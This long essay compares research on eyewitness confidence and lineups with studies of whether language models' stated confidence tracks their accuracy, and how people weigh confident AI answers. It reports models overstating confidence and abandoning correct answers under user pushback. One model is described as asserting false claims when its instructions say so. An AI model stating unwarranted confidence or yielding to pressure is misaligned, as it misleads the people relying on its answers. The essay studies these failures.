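A suspect's resemblance to the culprit can mislead a witness even when nobody intends it. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault that another man committed. He became a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help so, unsurprisingly, he also looked like the man she remembered. When someone becomes a suspect this way, the lineup fillers have to resemble the sketch too.

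Before the lineup, someone should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in it. Witnesses tend to assume that their job is to find him, and the warning tells them that choosing nobody can be the right answer. But Quinlivan and colleagues found that the warning did little good when witnesses had already heard something suggesting that the culprit would be in the lineup.

The officer running a lineup shouldn't know who the suspect is, because even an honest officer with a neutral script can influence a witness's confidence. This precaution is called double-blind testing. Garrioch and Brimacombe gave volunteers a neutral script for running a lineup and led some of them to expect a particular person to be the culprit. The real culprit was never in the lineup, but witnesses who chose the expected person reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation.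 Every administrator denied giving any feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

Finally, the officer should record how confident the witness is when she makes her identification. Psychologists haven't agreed on how to ask about confidence. Older guidance was to use the witness's own words, while more recent recommendations favour a scale of words or numbers (Arndorfer and Charman, 2022, *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*).

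### How feedback changes confidence

The police investigating Jennifer Thompson's rape broke several of these rules. They showed her a set of photographs in which every man was a suspect. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before picking Ronald Cotton and saying, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her choice, and later she picked him again from a live lineup. The real attacker, Bobby Poole, was in neither the photographs nor the lineup. By the trial in 1985 she was sure, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

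Thompson later wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she looked at the photographs. She was sincere, but feedback can change both how sure people are and how sure they remember being.

Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that feedback can change how confident witnesses remember being. In experiments of this kind, witnesses identify the wrong person, and some then hear a remark like "Good, you identified the suspect". The researchers then ask them all how confident they were when they made the choice. Witnesses who heard the remark remember being much more confident than those who didn't, and also report having had a better view and paid closer attention. Most of those who heard it in the 1998 study said it hadn't affected them, but it had influenced them just as much as it influenced those who said it might have.

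Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined the results of such studies in 2014 and found that confirming feedback raised confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. That would typically make an average witness more confident than about 84% of the witnesses who heard no feedback. The feedback has a smaller effect on witnesses who chose correctly, so it narrows the gap in confidence between the two groups and makes confidence less useful for telling them apart.

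This is why Wixted and Wells think courts should ignore any confidence that a witness expresses later, including at trial. They argue that in most of the DNA cases, jurors would have had good reason for doubt if they had known how hesitant the witness was at first. Low confidence is a bad sign however the police ran the lineup, but high confidence is a good sign only if they ran it well.

### Real lineups and the critics

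The figures for ideal lineups matter less if few real lineups are ideal. As recently as 2001, no US jurisdiction used double-blind lineups. Many do now, but others still don't, and lineups meant to be fair can still be unfair. In one part of the Houston study, people who had never seen the crime could use the description to pick out the suspect too often for a fair lineup.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, the psychologists Loftus and Greenspan praised Wixted and Wells for drawing attention to "important new findings". But the article also raises the question of what anyone can conclude in the many cases where conditions are not pristine. One danger is that a prosecutor will quote the 97% figure for a lineup that did not meet those conditions.

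Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) are more optimistic. They stress that poor conditions can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy but don't always destroy it. They think a jury may learn more from the witness's initial confidence than from whether the police followed every rule. That comparison may be right, since confident witnesses at most of the unfair lineups still did better than chance. But a drop in accuracy from 97% to 70% means 30 mistaken identifications per hundred confident ones instead of 3, which is too many to overlook in a criminal trial.

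Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is how often the police put the culprit in the lineup. It was 50% in most of the experiments. In the 15 that measured confidence on a 0–100 scale, a highly confident identification of the suspect was about 33 times as likely when the suspect was guilty as when he was innocent. If that ratio stayed the same but only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, such identifications would be right about 79% of the time.

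Nobody knows the true base rate, but it may often be low. The Houston researchers estimated that the base rate in their study was 35%. In a national survey, more than a third of US investigators thought they needed no evidence against someone before putting them in a lineup. In a study of 306 northern California lineups that had led to an identification, police had no prior evidence in 40% and only minimal evidence in another 30%.

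The cases that reach a jury are also a biased sample. Suppose, as Wixted and Wells do, that highly confident witnesses make 10,000 identifications and 98% are right. If all 200 innocent people go to trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty people plead guilty, 200 innocent and 294 guilty defendants are tried. About 40% of the defendants at trial are then innocent, even though only 2% of the identifications were wrong. Wixted and Wells show that under less extreme assumptions, accuracy at trial can be as high as 96%. Still, an expert can't present the accuracy rate of lineup identifications to a jury as the chance that a particular defendant is guilty.

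Confident witnesses still make some errors when the lineup is fair. The 86% in the black-eye experiment was well below the usual figure for fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for it. The relationship between confidence and accuracy is also weaker for children and for witnesses who reject the whole lineup. The critics are right that the 97% figure doesn't apply to eyewitnesses in general. But their objections also undermine the blanket advice to ignore confidence, because following it means ignoring early hesitation, and paying attention to that hesitation would have helped people like Cotton.

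### Counterparts for a language model

Most of these conditions have a rough equivalent when someone questions a model. The table adds a sixth condition, implicit in the other five, that this is the first test.

| Condition for an eyewitness | What it prevents | Possible counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| One suspect among known-innocent fillers | A guess that passes for recognition | Plausible options that the tester knows are wrong |
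| A suspect who doesn't stand out | Choosing from a clue in the lineup | A neutral prompt that doesn't hint at the wanted answer |
| A warning that the culprit may be absent | Choosing someone just to be helpful | A clear option to decline or answer "none of these" |
| An administrator who doesn't know the suspect | Unintended steering | A fixed set of prompts, written by someone who doesn't know which answer is wanted |
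| Confidence recorded at once | Inflation by later feedback | Confidence recorded with the answer, before any follow-up |
| A first identification | Familiarity from earlier tests | The first answer in a new conversation |

Suppose a prosecutor wants a model to find a ringleader in 40,000 phone messages. The prompt "Confirm that Lewis was directing the group" fails the second condition badly, as did the 3M expert witness's instruction to show that 3M was 0% at fault. "Who was directing the group?" is better, but it still implies that somebody was, like telling a witness that the culprit is in the lineup. A fairer prompt would ask whether the messages show anyone directing the group and allow the model to answer that they don't. The prosecutor should keep the model's first answer and its stated confidence, not just the answer it gives after an hour of encouragement.

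The comparison with fillers works less well. Most mistaken witnesses in a lineup choose a filler, who is known to be innocent, so the mistake is obvious. A model's wrong answer to an open question has no such marker. If it names the wrong contact, that person becomes the suspect. The fair comparison for a model's confident answers is therefore the 84.9% accuracy that Brewer and Wells found when every wrong pick counted, not the 97% that results from excluding filler picks.

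A model's first answer is also not always its best. A witness can't go back for another look at the crime, so later confidence usually comes from rehearsal or from other people. A model may have a good reason to become more confident, for example if it looked something up between its first and second answers. The rule should be to record what changed between the two answers. If the only change was that the user said "Are you sure? I think it's Lewis", the added confidence is no evidence that the second answer is right.

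Researchers also have less reason to expect findings about one model's confidence to apply to another's, because models differ in their training. Human memories work in broadly similar ways, so researchers can apply findings from experiments on volunteers to a robbery victim.

The largest difference favours the model, because testers can measure its reliability directly. A witness has one memory of one event, and each test can alter it. A court can't repeat the crime to learn how often this witness is right when she says she's sure, so it has to rely on averages from other people. But a tester can run the same model that produced the evidence on thousands of cases with known answers, each in a new conversation.

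Ideal conditions are less essential for a model than for a witness. Real users ask leading questions, argue with the answers and seldom mention that "I don't know" would be acceptable. A tester can question the model in the same way on cases with known answers and measure how many more of its confident answers are wrong than under ideal conditions.

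## Does a model's stated confidence track its accuracy?

Tests of whether models' confidence tracks their accuracy have had mixed results. Some 2026 models decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly. But the confidence percentages models give for their answers are often far too high, and a user can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it just by objecting.

### How training produces a confident sentence

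Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict a huge collection of human writing. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so the collection contains many sentences that give one and few that say "I don't know when she was born". Even if the collection doesn't include a particular person's birthday, the model still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like.

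The model's uncertainty is still there in its probabilities, but readers can't see it. Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and reasonably spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. To answer, the software has to pick one. It might write "15 June", worded just as it would be if the model had given that date a probability of 99%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

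They also proved that a model can learn to make such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take a list in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a set probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the list that it misjudges, the error rate of its own writing is at least:

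$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid responses to a question, $|E|$ is the number of plausible wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 30% of statements about birthdays will therefore give a wrong date at least 59% of the time.

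For facts that follow no pattern, the paper has a simpler estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The number of facts that appear once is a good guide to how many never appeared at all. (None of this makes errors unavoidable. A program with a fixed list of answers that said "I don't know" to everything else would make none.)

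The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example conversations and then reward the answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward trains the model to favor them too.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how post-training affects calibration by comparing versions of six models from before and after it (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to each of the four options. After post-training, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in error came from the training and a little from the chat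 format. OpenAI had reported a similar loss of calibration for GPT-4 in 2023.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model has learned the answers to 60. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it should get about 10 more right and score about 70, so it ranks higher despite giving about 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

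They suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Guessing raises the expected score only if $p$, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guessing model's expected score falls to 60 + 10 − 90, or −20, while the model that declines to guess still gets 60.

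This shows that developers have had a reason to build models that guess. It doesn't show how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, since pretraining and human preferences also contribute.

### Models that decline to answer

At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, now penalises wrong answers to factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer and score zero for refusals. Net scores range from −100 to 100. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

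The scores are now much higher, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 93% of Gemini's and about 76% of Claude's were right, so a plain answer from Gemini deserves more weight on questions like these.

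The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Another Gemini 4 model, Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. This rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Newer models can be less cautious than their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Measurements of how far to trust Mythos 5's answers would therefore have to be repeated for Mythos 5.1.

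Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert false claims when told to in its standing instructions, if the harm seemed low. A confident statement may therefore reflect what a company told the model to say.

A model's refusal to answer is a crude signal of its confidence. Refusals can separate likely errors from likely correct answers, a form of discrimination, but they can't show whether the answers a model is "80% sure" of are correct 80% of the time.

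### Confidence on a scale from 1 to 100

Some published calibration scores mostly measure accuracy. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. The model's score rose by that number if the answer was right and fell by it if the answer was wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 13,795 points, which Saadat and Nemzer took as a sign of good calibration. But it had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Its score is what we would expect from a very accurate model whose confidence carried no information at all. (It is also compatible with some better patterns, and the total alone can't tell us which one Gemini followed.)

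The evidence is better for GPT-5.2, although it scored only 8,543. It got 133 questions right and 67 wrong, so it could have earned at most 6,600 by stating the same confidence every time. Its average confidence must therefore have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and was at most 71 for the wrong ones. The same reasoning shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more confident on average when it was right, and its average for wrong answers was at most 76.

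Llama 4 Scout scored −1,785, which Saadat and Nemzer describe as systematic overconfidence. But it got only 73 questions right, and a model with the same accuracy that correctly stated a confidence of 36.5 every time would have scored lower, at −1,971.

### Why a model rates its own answers too highly

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with all four options of each MMLU question, including those the model would have rejected.

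Confidence rose by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when measured by a stated percentage and 27 when measured on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The increase also varied widely between models. Stated percentages rose by less than 2 points for the larger Llama model but by 35 for the larger Qwen model.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Language models often agree with users too readily, but that tendency would have made the totals higher for the user's answers than for the model's own. The researchers think a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the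 answer is right.

The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining, and anyone with access to the model can do it. On MMLU, it cut the expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 for the "true" measure, 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale.

Those gains probably overstate how well the method works. Three quarters of the options were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The gains were generally smaller when the researchers ran tests without listed options. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average improvement for percentages was 0.08, and two of the three larger models improved by less than 0.01. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 stated percentages 11 points higher for its own answers, and the method reduced its calibration error by 0.09.

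It is less clear that the remedy helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers don't report AUROC, and they saw no clear separation between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers. One encouraging sign was that confidence in a group of wrong answers was close to zero when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

### When someone questions the answer

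In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in an answer, then asked the question again with no trace of that answer, which nobody can do with a human witness. Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Before its second choice, it received advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with its first choice, disagreed or was blank. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

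Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice was blank, and so added no information, Gemma's confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been if the first answer was hidden, but ended up 21 points too high if it was visible.

Opposing advice had too much influence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should then fall to:

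$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

That is a drop of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as this rule requires. In this example, a drop 2.6 times as large would lower the model's confidence to 37% and reverse its answer. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as the rule requires.

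Gemma even gave weight to an adviser that the prompt described as right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. When this adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, it usually switched if its initial confidence had been below 77%. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. (All these figures come from the probabilities of the answers, so a percentage that the model stated might behave differently.)

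Real users seldom say how accurate they are. They are more likely to ask "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer put that question to their four models. In a separate run, they told the models "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was correct.

| Model | Right at first, of 200 | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 lost, 7 corrected | 14 lost, 11 corrected |
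| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 lost, 6 corrected | 30 lost, 11 corrected |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 lost, 10 corrected | 93 lost, 11 corrected |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 lost, 12 corrected | 14 lost, 18 corrected |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers after a three-word question. A lawyer who cross-examined it this way would have made it abandon twelve right answers for every wrong one it corrected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the question well but abandoned 71% of its right answers when contradicted. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

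AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have a similar problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking agents "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of their answers, while explicit false objections changed 15–34%.

A model can be highly confident in its first answer and still abandon it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added a wrong answer to the prompt without attributing it to anyone. Even when models had given their first answer a probability above 99%, they switched 52–70% of the time. Across the tests, initial confidence was a poor predictor of which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. After switching, the models also gave the wrong answers high probabilities, so they would have seemed sure of themselves to anyone who measured confidence only at the end.

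*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a user's objection from the effect of any answer the user suggested. The small, open models it tested, such as Qwen2.5-7B, rarely corrected an error unless the user supplied an answer, and they often accepted that answer whether it was right or wrong. Of 81 errors that remained after one repeat of the question, asking several more times corrected two, starting a new chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%.

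As a conversation went on, Qwen's stated confidence fell, even when its accuracy stayed the same, while another measure of its confidence, the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, often rose.

Testers should record a model's confidence in its first answer before anyone reacts to it, as police should with an eyewitness, and note how they asked for it. A model tends to report higher confidence when it sees the answer as its own than when it rates the same answer in a user's message. Either method could be useful if the tester has checked it on cases where the correct answer is known, but a validation study of one doesn't apply to the other.

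Relevant evidence can correct errors that repeated questioning doesn't. When Tran gave the models one retrieved sentence, they corrected 67–76% of their persistent errors if the sentence contained the right answer and at most 12% if it didn't.

### What makes calibration worse or better

Harder questions can make a model overconfident if it states the same confidence while getting fewer answers right. Unfamiliar subjects can be a bigger problem, because the model's confidence may also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Vandeventer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' assessments of their own answers became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. For the same reason, finding that a model's confidence is reliable in English is weak evidence that it is reliable in Hindi.

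An agent that is well calibrated on short questions can still be overconfident about long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. If the agent is correctly 95% sure of each step, its chance of completing the task is only 36%. Reporting 95% confidence in the final product because every step looked fine would greatly overstate its chance of success.

Giving a model permission to decline can also make it withhold correct answers. When Tran offered Qwen an explicit option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of its persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Abstaining was therefore only about 1.5 times as common for wrong answers as for right ones.

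Training can make a model's stated confidence track its accuracy more closely. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives a model one point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

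In theory, a model could earn the maximum score under this reward by never answering. This model still answered questions, and the share of all questions it got right fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut wrong answers substantially without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

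Testers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma's scores by 3.3, which turns 99% into 80% and 90% into 66% on a question with two options. After rescaling, Gemma had an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88 on the city questions.

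Rescaling doesn't change the AUROC with only two options, and it can't undo the effect of pressure. In the experiments with unattributed wrong answers, rescaling never changed which answer ranked first.

Asking the same question several times can reveal that a model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. It is less useful when a model keeps making the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three every time, but the right answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, gets it right.

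### Where confidence does track accuracy

The best evidence that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy comes from short questions with one checkable answer, when testers have studied the same model on similar questions. On two-option questions, a model's probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones well, and rescaling can make them roughly match how often the model is right. The best 2026 models decline factual questions often enough that their choosing to answer is some evidence that the answer is right. The percentages that models state have a weaker record. On maths problems, GPT-5.2's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they were also higher when an answer appeared to be its own.

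None of these tests supports taking "certainly" at face value in a long report, or after a user has spent an hour arguing with the model. The answers in these tests were short statements of fact, much like Copilot's claim about the West Ham match and unlike a judgement about who was directing a group in 40,000 phone messages.

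## Do people give confident AI statements the right weight?

Screening expert evidence makes most sense if jurors can't discount a confident error on their own. If they can, a judge could let them hear a model's answer and trust them to weigh it properly. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this with human speakers for decades, and more recently with chatbots. People tend to believe a confident speaker until they learn that the speaker has been wrong, and AI users often don't find out when a model has been wrong.

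### When a confident witness makes a mistake

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested how an error affects a witness's credibility. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that the thief left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim had said.

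Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither had made a mistake, but less credible when both had. The mistake hurt the uncertain witness so little that students were as likely to convict on that testimony as on the testimony of a confident witness who made no mistake. In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident. They preferred the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day.

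MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney think listeners assume that confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. But listeners don't always respond to such evidence. *Judging guilt and accuracy* (Dodson and Dobolyi, 2017) cites an experiment by Brewer and Burke in which a highly confident witness first said that a robber had threatened to shoot and later said there had been no threat. The contradiction made no difference to people's judgements of guilt. Perhaps a contradiction is easier to ignore than a mistake that someone else has exposed, because it doesn't show which version is true.

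### Why the correction needs feedback

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how much people could learn about an adviser's accuracy. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice and could then revise their guesses. The researchers told them that the advisers, who were fictional, had seen full-body photographs. Confident advisers said they were 85% to 100% sure, and hesitant ones 25% to 35%. Half of each kind got the first five photographs right, and the other half got all five wrong.

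The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 scores 0.7.

In the first study, 184 people learned the right answer after each of the first five photographs. They rated the confident but inaccurate adviser lowest for credibility, at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the hesitant and inaccurate one. But people still moved their answers about halfway towards those of advisers with a record of errors, perhaps because they believed the advisers had seen better photographs.

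A second study, with 377 people, gave some of them free feedback and others none.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

When feedback was free, accuracy determined how persuasive an adviser was, and the small advantage for confident advisers could easily have been due to chance. Without feedback, people couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones almost completely.

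A third group could exchange one lottery ticket for feedback before each photograph. They could win at most two tickets per photograph, so it was often sensible to decline. But 53% of those with a hesitant adviser got feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser, although both advisers were wrong equally often. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to seek the feedback that would have corrected their trust in it.

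AI users are often like the people who had no feedback or had to pay for it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract is binding may not learn for years, if ever, whether the answer was right. Even when users catch an error, they may not learn much about how reliable the next answer will be, because the same chatbot answers questions on subjects as different as tax law and skin rashes.

### What jurors do with an expert's wording

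Courts can't usually show jurors an expert's past mistakes one by one, so they have tried to make experts speak more cautiously. Firearms examiners, who compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases, used to tell juries that a mark could have come from only one gun in the world. Some judges now require them to use more modest wording.

In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), 1,420 people received a summary of a criminal case with one of seven versions of the examiner's conclusion. Guilty verdicts were three times as common after a "match" as after an inconclusive result. Adding a phrase such as "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" made no difference. Only the statement that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" had a smaller effect, and it still doubled the rate of guilty verdicts.

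More recent research had a similar result. Stetson University (2025) quotes a judge's account of a study in which 47.3% of participants voted guilty when the examiner made an identification, 47.6% when the examiner said the marks were "consistent with" the gun, and 32.7% when the examiner said "cannot exclude". Marks that are consistent with one gun may also be consistent with many others, but participants seem to have taken the phrase to mean "match".

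Even a phrase that lowers the average weight jurors give to matches does not help anyone pick out the errors. If examiners say "cannot exclude" after every match, jurors will convict less often whether the match is right or wrong.

Telling jurors how often a method fails can also change their verdicts. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people written testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Hearing an error rate cut the odds of a guilty vote on fingerprint evidence by about two thirds. If half the jurors would otherwise have convicted, about 24% would after hearing it. The error rate had no clear effect on voice evidence, perhaps because people were already sceptical of an unfamiliar technique. Chatbots are familiar, so an error rate might also lower people's trust in them, but that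 is a guess.

In a second firearms study, with 1,260 people, cross-examining the examiner didn't reliably lead jurors to discount the conclusion. DeLara's *Firearms Testimony* quotes the researchers' view that courtroom interventions "must be quite forceful to be effective". One forceful intervention is to call another expert. Mitchell and Garrett tested this in *Battling to a draw* (2021) with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service, and found that a defence expert can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. In one version, the defence expert only explained how fingerprint comparisons can go wrong.

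These results weaken the argument that a judge can admit a model's answer and rely on cross-examination to expose its faults. They also suggest that jurors can weigh such an answer sensibly if they hear an error rate or a good opposing expert. But most of the participants read a short summary on their own, while real jurors hear live witnesses and discuss the case.

### How listeners misread a witness's reasons

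Jurors also listen to why a witness is sure. The woman who identified Charles Rudd in the California case mentioned his nose, mouth and jaw area. Dodson and Dobolyi cite a study of 183 real cases in which about 30% of witnesses also mentioned a physical feature.

In one study, 300 people saw a series of lineups, each with the face a witness had picked and the witness's statement. Some statements gave only a level of confidence, such as "I am positive". Others added a visible feature ("I remember his chin") or something only the witness could know ("I would never forget him"). Participants then estimated the chance that the suspect was guilty, on a scale from 50% to 100%.

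When the witness was highly confident, the average estimate was 79% with no reason and 82% with a private reason, such as "I would never forget him". It fell to 69% when the witness mentioned a feature, such as the chin. The researchers think people looked at the chin, saw nothing special about it and decided it was a weak reason. People couldn't check the private reason, so they accepted it.

In 2015, Dodson and Dobolyi asked people to translate witnesses' statements into percentages. People gave lower numbers when a highly confident witness mentioned a feature, which suggested that they had misunderstood how sure the witness was. The researchers therefore recommended that police ask witnesses for a number. But in the 2017 paper, people still discounted witnesses who said "I am 100% certain" and then mentioned a feature, so asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. This discounting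 may be a mistake, because other research has found that people recognise faces more accurately when they can remember a specific feature.

Listeners look for reasons to doubt a confident statement rather than simply believing whoever sounds surest. But they check what is easy to check, which may be the wrong thing to check.

### What users think a model knows

The best-known experiment on how people judge a language model's answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the first part, 122 Americans each saw 40 exam or trivia questions, with an answer and explanation from one of three models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared how well these estimates and the model's internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones.

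| Model | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (a small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants did only a little better than guessing, which would score 0.5. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, partly because of how the researchers chose those questions. The questions covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy.

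Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is more serious, but it isn't clear that they were at fault. A model's ordinary explanations sound about as confident when the answer is likely to be wrong as when it is likely to be right, so the text gave participants little help in telling the difference.

In the second part, 179 other people read explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Their estimates rose and fell with these phrases, as they should, but also rose with the length of the explanation. People trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (a median of 34), but the long ones didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

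Extra reasons made people trust a model more, while a mention of a chin made them trust a witness less. This is probably because anyone can look at a chin, but few of these participants knew enough physics to check a paragraph about colliding carts. If so, long explanations should do less harm among people who know the subject.

Rathi and colleagues gave 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese the same choice as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, between relying on an AI agent and looking the answer up. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants relied on emphatic answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is so common in Japanese that it is a weaker sign of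 doubt. A model that hedges more in Japanese, as GPT-4o did, may therefore not protect its users any better.

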